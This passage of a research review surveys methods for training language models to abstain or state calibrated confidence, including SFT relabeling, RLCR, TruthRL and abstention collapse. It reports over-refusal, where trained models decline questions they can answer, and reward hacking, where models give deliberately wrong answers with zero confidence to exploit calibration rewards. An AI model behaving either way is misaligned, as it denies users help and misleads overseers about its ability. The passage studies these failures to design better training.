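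Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, offer an explanation. When a fine-tuning question is familiar, the model can connect it to the right answer through associations it already has. When the question is unfamiliar, the model can still reduce its loss by learning what answers to such questions usually look like. The best it can do without using the question is the single distribution P that minimizes

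sum over unfamiliar examples of loss(P, target response).

In SFT, this P is the mix of target responses in the unfamiliar examples. If those targets are specific names and dates, the model learns to produce specific names and dates whenever it does not know the answer.

The researchers tested this by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on two multiple-choice training sets that differed only in their unfamiliar examples. In one set, the correct answers to those examples were spread evenly over A to D, and in the other, half were B and half were C. The less familiar a new question was, the closer each model's predictions came to the mix of answers in its own unfamiliar examples.

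They then trained three models on trivia questions. The first was trained on the reference answer to every question, and it gave more wrong answers as questions became less familiar. The second was trained to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions, and it gave that response more often as questions became less familiar. The third had just as many "I don't know" targets, but on questions chosen without regard to familiarity, and its answers showed no such pattern. Relabelling therefore works by changing the model's default response to unfamiliar questions, and the "I don't know" labels have to be on questions that are unfamiliar to the model.

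Yang and colleagues found a similar benefit. About a quarter of their training questions were ones the model could hardly be expected to answer. When they fine-tuned it on reference answers to all the training questions, its accuracy on 1,000 separate questions it had previously answered correctly fell from 100% to 87.7%. When they replaced the reference answers to unknown questions with "I don't know" responses, accuracy fell only to 95.9%.

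*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reviews evidence for another mechanism, in which the words of an answer become more probable even in unrelated contexts after a model learns a new fact. Replacing the answer with "I don't know" should prevent this too, because the model is never trained on the new answer.

### The common recipe

Most methods follow the same steps, which Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, set out in general form:

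1. Ask the model each question in a dataset, once or several times.
2. Grade its responses against the reference answers.
3. Label a question "known" if the share of right responses reaches a threshold, and "unknown" otherwise.
4. Write a target response for each question according to its label.
5. Fine-tune the model on these targets with the usual next-token loss.

The threshold determines how cautious the model is trained to be. Yang and colleagues sampled ten responses to each question and counted it as known if at least one was right, a threshold of 0.1. Under the L/(1 + L) rule, that threshold is appropriate when the penalty for a wrong answer is only one ninth of a point. A developer who wants a more cautious model has to relabel the data and train again.

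*R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) asked the model each question once and kept the reference answer in every target. After the answer, it added a question about whether the model was sure, followed by "I am sure" for known questions and "I am unsure" for unknown ones. The user gets an answer to every question, with a warning when the model is unsure. But the model still trains on answers it didn't know, so R-Tuning doesn't remove the risk that Gekhman and colleagues identified.

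Zhang and colleagues also tried replacing the answers to unknown questions with expressions of uncertainty. On ParaRel, a set of factual questions, a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model with ordinary fine-tuning got 67 of every 100 questions right and 33 wrong. With replacement, it got 38 right and 6 wrong, and declined to answer 56. The model lost about as many right answers as wrong ones, so the tradeoff was worthwhile only if a wrong answer does at least as much harm as a right one does good. The tradeoff was much better on subject areas absent from the training data, where right answers fell from 42 to 23 and wrong ones from 58 to 7.

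Yang and colleagues' honesty tuning also replaces answers. The simplest version trains the model to apologize for being unable to answer unknown questions and to give one of its own correct responses to known ones. Another version adds a statement of confidence to the answers to known questions. A third, Multisample, trains on all ten sampled responses but replaces the wrong ones with "I don't know". If the model got a question right nine times out of ten, it trains on nine answers and one "I don't know", so its probability of abstaining should move towards its error rate on that question.

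The researchers tested a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat model on TriviaQA. In the table, "failures declined" covers questions that the original model failed and the trained model still didn't answer correctly. Over-abstention is the share of questions that the original model answered correctly and the trained one declined. Accuracy includes correct answers that expressed doubt.

| Method | Failures declined | Over-abstention | Accuracy |
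|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0% | 0% | 73.7% |
| Prompt that permits "I don't know" | 33.8% | 12.5% | 64.7% |
| Simple replacement | 47.7% | 9.9% | 71.3% |
| Confidence in words | 58.9% | 10.7% | 73.3% |
| Multisample | 67.7% | 15.9% | 68.9% |

Simple replacement was better than prompting on every measure. Training on degrees of confidence helped the model recognize more of its failures, although Multisample also made it decline more questions it could have answered. Multisample had little effect on the model's other abilities. GPT-4's average rating of its helpfulness on tasks such as summarization and creative writing fell from 8.62 to 8.56 out of 10.

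### Weighting examples by knowledge

A yes-or-no label for whether a model knows an answer treats a question it gets right once in five attempts the same as one it always gets right or one it never gets right. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) introduces knowledge-weighted fine-tuning, which makes the strength of training depend on how well the model knows the answer. The researchers asked Llama 3.2-3B, a base model, each question five times, with different worked examples in the prompt each time, and had another language model grade the responses. A question's knowledge score is the share of responses that were correct. On HaluEval, a set of general questions, 48% of questions scored 0, 12% scored 1, and the other 40% fell in between.

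Each example's loss is then multiplied by

weight = (5 × knowledge score + 1) ÷ 6.

A question the model always gets right has a weight of 1, one with a score of 0.4 has a weight of ½, and one it never gets right has a weight of ⅙. If the score is 0, the target is the reference answer followed by a special IDK token. The low weight limits how strongly the model trains on unfamiliar facts, a limit that ordinary R-Tuning lacks.

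The table compares the method with a version of R-Tuning adapted to use the same token. The row with equal weights shows the results of training on the new labels but giving every example the same weight. MedQA contains medical questions and SciQ scientific ones.

| | HaluEval | MedQA | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right answers marked IDK** | | | |
| R-Tuning | 50.2% | 75.3% | 44.4% |
| New labels, equal weights | 22.3% | 41.8% | 8.0% |
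| New labels, knowledge weights | 11.4% | 21.6% | 3.7% |
| **Wrong answers marked IDK** | | | |
| R-Tuning | 89.5% | 89.6% | 73.7% |
| New labels, knowledge weights | 56.1% | 51.1% | 22.2% |

The more careful labels produced most of the reduction in false warnings, and the weights reduced them further. But the model also left many more of its errors unmarked. On SciQ, nearly four in five wrong answers carried no warning. R-Tuning may therefore be preferable where an unmarked error is very harmful, even though it marks many right answers as uncertain.

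The researchers also tested where to put the IDK token. Placing it before the answer instead of after raised the share of right answers marked IDK from 11.4% to 26.8% on HaluEval, and from 3.7% to 15.6% on SciQ. They suggest that a model judges its answer better once it has written most of it. Using the token instead of an answer reduced accuracy by 9 to 11 percentage points on the three datasets. This version appears to make no false warnings, but only because a response that consists of the token alone can't contain a right answer, so its over-abstention is counted as lost accuracy instead.

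Placing the token after the answer is therefore best for accuracy, but the user still sees the wrong answer, with a warning attached. An application that needs abstention has to hide every answer marked with the token, including the correct ones.

### Learning confidence from self-agreement

Reference answers are expensive to collect across many subjects. Zhang and colleagues found they could instead label questions by how much ten sampled answers disagreed. Models trained on these labels were better at ranking right answers above wrong ones than models trained with standard R-Tuning in eight of twelve comparisons.

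*Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2025) uses this kind of signal in a two-stage method called EliCal. The method freezes the original weights of instruction-tuned models and adds small trainable modules and an output that gives a confidence score before the model answers. The first stage trains the score to match self-agreement, the share of twenty sampled responses that mean the same as the model's default answer. This needs no reference answers, so the researchers could use about 560,000 questions. The second stage trains the score on the actual share of correct responses for a much smaller set of questions.

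These are the average AUROC scores for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, multiplied by 100:

| Method | Familiar datasets | New datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Self-agreement, measured by sampling | 73.6 | 70.2 |
| First stage only | 71.2 | 69.7 |
| 1,000 graded questions, no first stage | 73.4 | 77.3 |
| EliCal with 1,000 graded questions | 84.4 | 84.5 |
| 560,000 graded questions, no first stage | 86.2 | 85.8 |

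With 1,000 graded questions, EliCal came within two points of training on the full set. The graded questions matter because a model can give the same wrong answer repeatedly. On 2WikiMultihopQA, whose questions require combining several facts, self-agreement had an AUROC of only 55.4, compared with 82.1 for EliCal.

The first stage takes a lot of computation because it generates twenty responses to each of 560,000 questions, or more than eleven million in total. But two responses per question worked just as well, with an AUROC of 84.4 on the familiar datasets. The method also produces only a number, so developers still have to choose a threshold and make the system abstain when the number falls below it. This does let them adjust how often the system abstains without retraining it.

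EliCal and honesty tuning start from models that have been through alignment, while R-Tuning and knowledge-weighted fine-tuning start from base models. The approach evidently works from both starting points, but these experiments don't show which is better.

### Over-abstention and its causes

The main objection to supervised abstention training is that models learn to decline to answer too often. Zhu and colleagues report that the basic method reduced accuracy from 45.1% to 28.6% on TriviaQA and from 24.7% to 15.9% on Natural Questions, a set of questions that people had typed into Google. They attribute the drop to two kinds of conflict in the training data.

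One problem arises when similar questions have opposite labels. Two questions about the birthplaces of minor footballers may look almost the same inside the model. If it happens to guess one of them correctly, it is trained to answer that question and decline the other, with little to tell them apart. Zhu and colleagues compared the model's internal representations of the questions and found many such pairs. Their solution, CRaFT, selects training data by certainty as well as correctness, keeping the known questions on which the model is most certain and the unknown ones on which it is least certain. This makes the groups easier to separate, but it also removes confident errors from the training data, which are the errors users are least likely to notice.

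The other conflict arises because fine-tuning changes what the model can answer. Zhu and colleagues briefly fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct on questions it already answered correctly and with certainty, then retested it on the rest. On MMLU, the model improved on 69% of the questions to which it had originally given the right option a probability below 0.5. Fine-tuning had therefore begun to make the "I don't know" labels for these questions outdated. CRaFT drops these questions from its training data.

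The 69% figure includes small improvements that still left the model wrong, and the corresponding figure on TriviaQA was only 12% to 23%, depending on the amount of training. But the R-Tuning results suggest that the problem can be large. The 13-billion-parameter base model answered 42% of the ParaRel test questions correctly before fine-tuning and 67% after ordinary fine-tuning. Labels based on its earlier responses would have marked as unknown many questions that it could soon answer, whether it had learned facts or just the expected form of answer.

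A possible remedy is to run ordinary SFT first, test the model again, and only then teach it to abstain. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* suggests this order but does not test it. Preference optimization or reinforcement learning could move the knowledge boundary again, so the claim that a finished base model has a stable boundary holds only until the model is trained further.

CRaFT improved on the basic recipe, but not by restoring right answers. Llama 3 8B's results on MMLU went from 64 right and 22 wrong per hundred questions under the basic recipe to 53 right and 10 wrong under CRaFT. In seven of the eight combinations of model and dataset, CRaFT gave fewer right answers. Its advantage is that it removed more wrong answers than right ones. Zhu and colleagues measure this with a score that works out as

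right answers − wrong answers × (original right ÷ original wrong),

where the ratio comes from the model before training. The penalty for an error is therefore about 2 for Llama 3 8B on MMLU but only 0.7 on Natural Questions, where the original model was less accurate. A developer with a fixed view of how harmful errors are might rank the methods differently. All the abstention training in these experiments also used four "I don't know" examples for every ordinary one, which probably encouraged the models to decline.

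### Transfer to new domains

Zhang and colleagues describe refusal as a "meta-skill" that carries over to new tasks. As evidence, they report tests of R-Tuning on unanswerable questions, such as ones about invented animals. After R-Tuning, the 13-billion-parameter model declined 96% to 98% of them, compared with 2% to 12% after ordinary fine-tuning.

Those tests contained only unanswerable questions, so a model that declined everything would have scored 100%. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* also includes answerable questions. On its invented-concepts dataset, the smaller R-Tuning model expressed doubt on 94% of the answerable questions and 100% of the unanswerable ones. The model trained with knowledge-weighted fine-tuning distinguished them somewhat better, expressing doubt on 50% of the answerable questions and 67% of the unanswerable ones. On another dataset, SelfAware, it expressed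 doubt more often on answerable questions (42%) than on unanswerable ones (16%). Many of SelfAware's unanswerable questions are ones that nobody could answer, whereas the training labels concerned facts that this particular model lacked. Training a model to recognize which facts it lacks may not teach it to recognize questions that nobody could answer.

Evidence on ordinary factual questions is mixed. On a set of unambiguous Natural Questions, a model trained only on TriviaQA with Multisample honesty tuning declined 65% of the questions it failed to answer correctly, almost the same share as on TriviaQA. But its over-abstention rate was higher, at 24% compared with 16% on TriviaQA. Zhu and colleagues found that training on MMLU transferred well to another multiple-choice science test. But training on TriviaQA transferred poorly to Natural Questions, where simply telling the untrained model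 that it could say "I don't know" scored better on the researchers' own metric. With CRaFT, Llama 3 8B got 19 right and 28 wrong per hundred, while the prompted model got 31 right and 39 wrong.

EliCal's results suggest that broader training data helps. When Ni and colleagues tested EliCal on MMLU, whose multiple-choice format was absent from the training data, it outperformed training on correctness alone, even when both methods used all 560,000 graded questions. Self-agreement describes the model's behaviour, so a score based on it may depend less on a question's subject or format.

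### Defining knowledge by the pretraining data

All these methods treat a question as unknown if the model fails to answer it. Kusuma and colleagues argue that a model can also fail because it was trained on a fact but can't express it reliably. They built a benchmark from TriviaQA questions, in which a question counts as answerable if Pythia's pretraining data contains the information needed to answer it.

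To decide whether a question was answerable, the researchers searched the corpus for documents containing both the answer and the main names in the question, and had Llama 3.1 8B judge whether any of up to 100 of them was sufficient to answer it. If none was, they searched by meaning and checked ten more passages. The test set has 10,672 answerable questions and 594 unanswerable ones. An earlier method had marked a question as unanswerable unless the model got it right every time. Of the questions it marked unanswerable, 94.7% were answerable by the new definition.

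That percentage is the same as the share of answerable questions in the whole test set. The earlier criterion may have marked nearly every question as unanswerable, or its labels may have been almost unrelated to the contents of the corpus. The new labels also contain errors. The judging model agreed with human annotators 82.8% of the time, and one mistaken "yes" among many documents is enough to make a question count as answerable.

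The supervised methods differed little on this benchmark. The F1 score was 30.8 for prompting alone, 39.8 for SFT with "I don't know" targets, 40.1 for R-Tuning, and 40.1 for SFT followed by DPO. The trained models still rarely declined unanswerable questions. This is a hard test of abstention training, because fewer than 5% of the training questions were unanswerable and Pythia's output probabilities were nearly the same for answerable and unanswerable questions. A system that searched the pretraining corpus for each question and declined when it found nothing useful reached 58.6, but the other methods could not consult those documents.

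The two definitions are useful for different decisions. Behaviour is the better basis for abstention labels, because a model that can't produce a fact should decline the question even if the fact appears in its training data. Developers can use the corpus to judge whether the model might learn to recall the answer with better training. If it might, an "I don't know" label could suppress knowledge that they would rather bring out.

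## The case for reinforcement learning that rewards admitting uncertainty

The labels used in supervised fine-tuning record what a model knew before fine-tuning began, and they can become outdated as the model changes. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem because it grades answers from the current model at every step. It also lets developers change the incentive to guess, which Kalai and colleagues argue is the main reason confident false answers survive post-training.

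### Why grading encourages guessing

Kalai and colleagues accept that pretraining leaves a base model with errors, but they don't think a finished model has to repeat them. A simple system could answer from a fixed database and a calculator, reply "I don't know" to everything else, and so never state a falsehood. They argue that errors persist because most of the tests developers use to compare and tune models give "I don't know" the same score as a wrong answer.

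Suppose two models can each reliably answer 60 of 100 questions, and their best guess on each of the other 40 has a 10% chance of being right. One model responds "I don't know" to those 40 and scores 60. The other guesses and scores 64 on average, so it ranks higher despite giving about 36 false answers. If one point were deducted for each wrong answer, the guessing model would score 28 on average and the other would still score 60.

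For this reason, Kalai and colleagues expect little benefit from more tests for false statements while the main leaderboards still reward guessing. Giving a model a search engine doesn't remove the incentive to guess either, because a guess has a higher expected score than an abstention when the search finds nothing useful.

If they are right, teaching abstention in pretraining or SFT has limited value on its own, because later training with right-or-wrong rewards would teach the model to guess again. But their proof is about test scores, and they ran no training experiment. The argument applies most directly to reinforcement learning on checkable answers, where the reward is often the test score.

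Their remedy is to state a confidence target t and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a mistake, with 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for abstaining. At a target of 75%, the deduction is 3 points. If it were only 2, an answer with a 70% chance of being right would earn 0.1 points on average, so a model would score higher by ignoring the instruction to abstain below the target.

Some exams already deduct points for wrong answers, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues want mainstream benchmarks to do the same, including SWE-bench, which tests whether models can repair software. They also want benchmarks to state the confidence target, so that a single model can do best at every target by adjusting when it answers. If the penalty is hidden, a model that answers readily does best when the penalty is small, and one that abstains readily does best when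 it is large. They call the ability to adjust to a stated target behavioural calibration. Auditors can check it by comparing accuracy and error rates across targets, without asking the model for a percentage.

### What different rewards encourage

A developer can turn such a scoring rule into a training reward in several ways. The simplest is a three-way reward, which gives +1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) proposes reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), in which the model always gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. Its reward is 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier penalty, which is the squared difference between q and that 1 or 0.

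The table gives the expected reward on a question where the model's best answer has a 30% chance of being right. In the last column, the model replies "I don't know", which the last two rewards score as a wrong answer.

| Reward | Answer with 100% confidence | Answer with 30% confidence | "I don't know" with 0% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong (1, 0) | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Three-way (+1, 0, −1) | −0.40 | −0.40 | 0 |
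| RLCR: correctness minus Brier penalty | −0.40 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Brier penalty alone | −0.70 | −0.21 | 0 |

The right-or-wrong reward favours guessing, and the three-way reward favours abstaining. Neither depends on the stated confidence. Under RLCR, the model does best by answering and admitting that it is only 30% sure. If p is the chance that the answer is right, the expected reward is

p − [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²] = p² − (q − p)².

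The final term is zero when the stated confidence equals the true chance of being right, so the expected reward is p². Training therefore rewards accuracy as well as calibration. If a model's chance of being right rises from 30% to 60%, and its stated confidence matches that chance in both cases, its expected reward rises from 0.09 to 0.36.

The Brier penalty alone has no such safeguard. A model that honestly reports 30% confidence has an expected reward of −0.21, but a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence is perfectly calibrated and earns 0, the highest possible reward. The deliberately wrong answer would have the higher expected reward on any question the model was not certain to get right.

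RLCR is also closely related to confidence targets. One way to score a model is to draw a target t at random, count the model's answer only if its stated confidence exceeds t, and apply the t/(1 − t) penalty if the answer is wrong. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, prove that averaging this score over targets never gives a model an incentive to answer badly or misstate its confidence. If the targets follow the density 2(1 − t), which makes low targets more common, the average is exactly the RLCR reward. RLCR therefore trains a model for every confidence target at once, instead of the single target used by a three-way reward.

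### Abstention as a response: TruthRL

*TruthRL* (2025) uses the three-way reward with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. GRPO samples a group of responses to each question and calculates an advantage for each response. The advantage is the response's reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

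Suppose a group contains one false answer and one "I don't know". A right-or-wrong reward scores them equally, so both have an advantage of zero and the model doesn't learn to prefer either one. With the three-way reward, their average reward is −0.5, so the abstention has an advantage of +1 and the false answer −1.

The three-way reward can also discourage needless abstention, because "I don't know" has a negative advantage whenever the group contains more right answers than wrong ones. In *TruthRL*, abstention became less common during training in groups that included both an abstention and at least one right answer, and more common in groups where abstaining was the better response. The method can only strengthen responses that the model already produces, so a model that never says "I don't know" may first need examples of it.

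### How abstention can take over

*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows that penalties for wrong answers can make a model stop answering altogether, even on questions it can answer and where the scoring rule favours answering. The usual KL penalty doesn't prevent this.

Let a be the probability that the model answers a question, and m the expected score for answering it. Training adjusts a through an internal score, or logit, and a small change in the logit changes a by a(1 − a) times as much. The reward therefore pushes on the logit with a strength of

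a(1 − a) × m.

The KL penalty pulls the logit back towards its starting value with a strength of

a(1 − a) × β × (distance from the starting value),

where β is the weight of the penalty. Both contain the factor a(1 − a), which is 0.25 when the model answers half the time, about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time, and about 0.0001 when it answers 0.01% of the time. As the model stops answering, the reward and the KL penalty both lose their power to change its behaviour.

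This would do little harm if the model learned about each question separately, because training would still push it to answer wherever m was positive. But questions share the parameters that control whether the model answers. Suppose half the questions have a 90% chance of a right answer and half have a 20% chance, and a right answer earns 1 point while a wrong one loses 4.5. The expected score for answering is 0.45 on the easy questions and −3.4 on the hard ones, or about −1.5 overall. The quickest way to reduce this loss is to answer all questions less often. By the time the model has stopped answering hard questions, it may also have nearly stopped answering easy ones, and it then receives almost no signal to start again.

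A developer watching the reward might not notice the model moving towards total abstention, because the reward rises steadily from about −1.5 towards zero as the model abstains more, which looks like improvement. The KL penalty is also too small to outweigh the gain from abstaining on everything. If the starting model answers 88% of the time, total abstention adds about 2.1 × β to the penalty. Che and colleagues give 0.05 as the upper end of typical values for β, so the added penalty is about 0.1 points, while the model was losing roughly 1.3 points per question.

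In their analysis, the collapse occurs only when all three conditions hold: answering every question loses points on average, the questions share a limited internal signal, and abstention is a response the model chooses during training.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation causes a separate problem. Once a model rarely answers, most groups contain at most one answer. In a group of eight with one answer and seven abstentions, a right answer has an advantage of about +2.6 and a wrong one about −2.6, whether the penalty is 1 point or 9. Answering then becomes more likely whenever the chance of being right exceeds 50%, regardless of the intended threshold. With a penalty of 4.5, the threshold should be 82%, so training encourages answers with a 50% to 82% chance of being right, which the model should withhold. As the model answers these questions more often, the intended penalty takes effect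 again and discourages answering. The group size ends up determining how often the model answers them.

Developers can avoid this second problem by leaving out the division by the standard deviation, as Damani and colleagues and Tan and colleagues did. That doesn't prevent the collapse itself, which Che and colleagues produced in full language models with an algorithm that omits this division.

Researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mix of questions from TriviaQA and PopQA. The mix was chosen so that a model that answered every question would lose points. The first token of each response determined whether the model answered or refused. On 500 separate questions that the model could answer well, its median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps in all three runs. When forced to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time, so it had learned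 to refuse questions it could still answer.

A control experiment supports their explanation. When the researchers removed the reward signal from the hard questions and changed nothing else, the median probability of answering the easy ones stayed at 1.000. At the end of the collapsed run, the reward gradient was zero and the KL gradient was below 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. The reward gradient in the control run was 108.

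The 7-billion-parameter version started out more cautious, answering only 51% of its answerable questions when it could abstain. Its probability of answering also collapsed within ten steps and stayed near 0.0001 for about 6,000 steps. Between steps 6,300 and 7,900 it recovered, but only for some questions, with the median returning to 1.0 and the mean reaching 0.65. This was a single run, and few developers would keep training a model for thousands of steps after it stopped answering.

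These experiments show that the collapse can happen, but not how common it would be in ordinary training. The researchers chose the question mixtures to meet their conditions, used one family of models, and didn't test refusals written in free text. The researchers also explain why *TruthRL* could reduce false answers without runaway refusal. Its penalty of 1 already implies a threshold of 50%, so dividing by the standard deviation leaves the threshold unchanged, and its training data may have made the average reward for answering positive. *Honesty Is a Race* gives independent reason for concern, since its model abstained on nearly every problem when the penalty implied a 90% threshold.

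### Training a confidence report instead

Che and colleagues recommend removing abstention from training. During training, the model answers every question and reports its confidence. Developers apply a threshold to that confidence only once the model is in use. A wrong but confident report still produces a strong training signal, so the model never reaches a point where it stops answering and stops learning.

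Their reward resembles RLCR's but gives correctness twice the weight. Under RLCR, the best expected reward is p², where p is the chance of a right answer. This curve is nearly flat when p is small, so raising p from 0% to 10% adds only 0.01 to the reward. With double weight on correctness, the best expected reward is p² + p (leaving out a constant), and the same improvement adds 0.11.

On the question mixture that had caused the collapse, this training raised the 1.5B model's coverage from 47% to between 78% and 81%, and its accuracy from 43% to 69%. The 7B model finished with 98% coverage and 94% accuracy. These runs don't show whether a model can learn to state its confidence in words, because a simple classifier read the confidence from the model's internal state.

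Damani and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B to state its confidence, using 20,000 questions from HotpotQA that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one of the two relevant paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. For each question, the model had to reason, give an answer, analyse what might be wrong with that answer, and state a confidence.

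The table compares RLCR with training on correctness alone. The classifier is a second 7B model trained to judge the correctness-only model's answers.

| | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| **HotpotQA** | | | |
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Correctness only, with classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| **Average of six other datasets** | | | |
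| Base model | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness only | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness only, with classifier | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR greatly improved calibration and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point on HotpotQA. The researchers also claim that ordinary reinforcement learning harms calibration. Training on correctness alone did make calibration worse on the other datasets, where accuracy barely changed. On HotpotQA, it reduced ECE from 0.53 to 0.37, but apparently only because accuracy rose to 63%. That ECE and accuracy, with an AUROC of 0.50, are what one would expect from a model that reports near-certainty on every question.

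Calibration transferred only partly to unfamiliar datasets. RLCR's ECE of 0.21 was the lowest in the comparison, but it is still large enough to mislead users. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to incompatible answers across repeated samples.

The reward accounted for most of the improvement in calibration. The RLCR model's ECE on HotpotQA was only 0.09 even without the written analysis of uncertainty. Asking the correctness-only model to write the same kind of analysis reduced its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

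On mathematics, RLCR had the same ECE as the separate classifier (0.10) but was worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.67 compared with 0.78. SFT on 500 examples of uncertainty analysis before the reinforcement learning raised RLCR's AUROC to 0.78 but reduced accuracy on other subjects from 50.9% to 43.8%, possibly because the model lost some of what it had learned earlier.

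A model trained with RLCR doesn't learn to say "I don't know", because attempting an answer and reporting low confidence always gets at least as much reward as abstaining. As with EliCal, developers who want the model to abstain have to apply a threshold to its reported confidence themselves.

### Rewards that models can exploit

Tan and colleagues tested whether models exploit a badly designed confidence reward by training three small instruction-tuned models with different rewards. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct on two sets of mathematics problems, BigMath and DeepMath, and on a version of HotpotQA with two paragraphs removed from each question. The logarithmic penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the stated confidence assigns to the actual result, so it has no upper limit.

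| Reward | BigMath, hard | DeepMath, easy | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 32.3% | 53.1% | 62.7% | 21.0% |
| Brier penalty alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Logarithmic penalty alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Correctness minus logarithmic penalty | 27.5% | 0.0% | 20.2% | 2.0% |
| Correctness minus double Brier penalty | 31.9% | 0.0% | 53.0% | 9.6% |
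| Correctness minus Brier penalty (RLCR) | 31.2% | 51.1% | 63.2% | 20.3% |

With either penalty alone, the model learned to give wrong answers with almost no confidence, and some of its final responses were "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. A developer who looked only at calibration would have considered this training a success.

Even with a reward for correctness, a model can earn more by giving a deliberately wrong answer if the confidence penalty is too large. With a double Brier penalty, the best expected reward for trying to answer correctly is p(2p − 1), where p is the chance of being right. This is negative when p is below 50%, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns zero. With the logarithmic penalty, the same incentive appears when p is below about 65%. On HotpotQA, the double penalty reduced accuracy by about 16% on easy questions and by more than half on hard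 ones, as one would expect if the model was giving up on questions it was likely to get wrong. RLCR's penalty is the largest Brier penalty that avoids this incentive.

However, a sound incentive doesn't guarantee good training. The researchers' conditions specify which behaviour earns the most reward, but not whether a particular training run will produce it. One other reward that met these conditions reduced accuracy on easy DeepMath problems to 33.1%, compared with 53.1% for a reward based on correctness alone.

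Developers can also prevent this kind of exploitation by settling the model's answers before training it to state its confidence. Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, did this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They sampled several answers to each question, measured how much their meanings varied, and used questions with known answers to convert that variation into a probability of error. They then gave the model more reward the closer its stated uncertainty was to this probability.

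On trivia questions, the model trained on a smoother target had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 7.2%, compared with 15.7% for a model trained with a Brier reward on the same kind of fixed answers. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems that neither model had trained on, its ECE was 3.2%, compared with 33.3% for the Brier-trained model. Brier training made calibration on GSM8K worse, since the untrained model had an ECE of 22.3% when it reasoned before stating its uncertainty. Both trained models were about equally good at giving right answers more confidence than wrong ones. The result suggests that a smoother training target may transfer better than a series of right-or-wrong outcomes, though it comes from one model and one unfamiliar dataset.

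Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, instead mainly reward a model for stating a confidence that matches how consistently it gives the same answer, which they call faithful calibration. A model that always repeats the same mistake would be faithful if it reported high confidence, so they add smaller rewards for accuracy and for ordinary calibration, which compares confidence with the facts. They also ask the model to predict how faithful its own confidence is, and give extra weight to good responses when that prediction is accurate. A second model then turns the percentages into phrases such as "probably". Liu and colleagues report better faithful calibration across ten tasks with no loss of accuracy. Faithful calibration helps users learn what the model would usually answer, but they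 still need ordinary calibration to know whether to believe it.

### Whether models follow a stated threshold

Kalai and colleagues hope that a single model will adjust its behaviour to the confidence target in its instructions. Moon found little sign of this in small open models. At a target of 75%, all twelve checkpoints scored worse than a model that always abstains. With the original wording of the rule, raising the target from 50% to 90% even reduced abstention by 5.5 percentage points. Individual checkpoints were also inconsistent on up to 40% of questions, for example declining at one target and answering at a higher one.

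Poor knowledge of their own accuracy doesn't fully explain this. Moon also told the models the probability that a proposed answer was correct, so they only had to compare it with the target. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the target and 1 means following it exactly, the twelve checkpoints averaged 0.037. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31, but the rate at which they abstained on their own answers still changed by only about three percentage points as the target rose.

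Training helped somewhat. Moon fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on examples that stated targets of 50% and 90%. The model then answered 31% of questions at the 50% target but only 17% at 30%, a target not used in training, although the lower target should have led it to answer more. A version trained on four targets did better, answering 64% of questions at 30%, 27% at 50% and 5% at 75%. Both versions were fragile, and answered about 93% of questions at the 75% target when asked to reply in only a few words.

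This was supervised training, but reinforcement learning has had similar difficulties. In one earlier experiment that Moon reviews, the model was trained by reinforcement learning with the target in the prompt, but its decisions remained insensitive to the target. In another, a single model trained on varying penalties responded weakly to them, while separate models for each penalty did better. Developers may therefore be able to train one fixed level of caution directly, but if they need adjustable caution, there is currently better evidence for training the model to report its confidence and applying the threshold outside the model.

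Leading commercial models respond to stated targets more than small ones do, but not enough. According to Moon, Kalai and colleagues tested four such models in the 2026 *Nature* version of their argument. The models abstained more as the target rose, but at targets of 75% and 90% all four scored below a model that never answers. Che and colleagues cite a broader 2025 test, AA-Omniscience, in which at least 33 of more than 36 leading models scored below zero when a wrong answer lost as many points as a right one gained.

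Developers' reports make it hard to tell whether newer training has changed this. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the nine recent releases they checked. Without calibration results from successive training stages, outsiders can't determine whether a commercial model guesses because training rewarded guessing, as Kalai and colleagues propose, or because it can't distinguish its wrong answers from its right ones.

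## The case for restoring calibration after alignment

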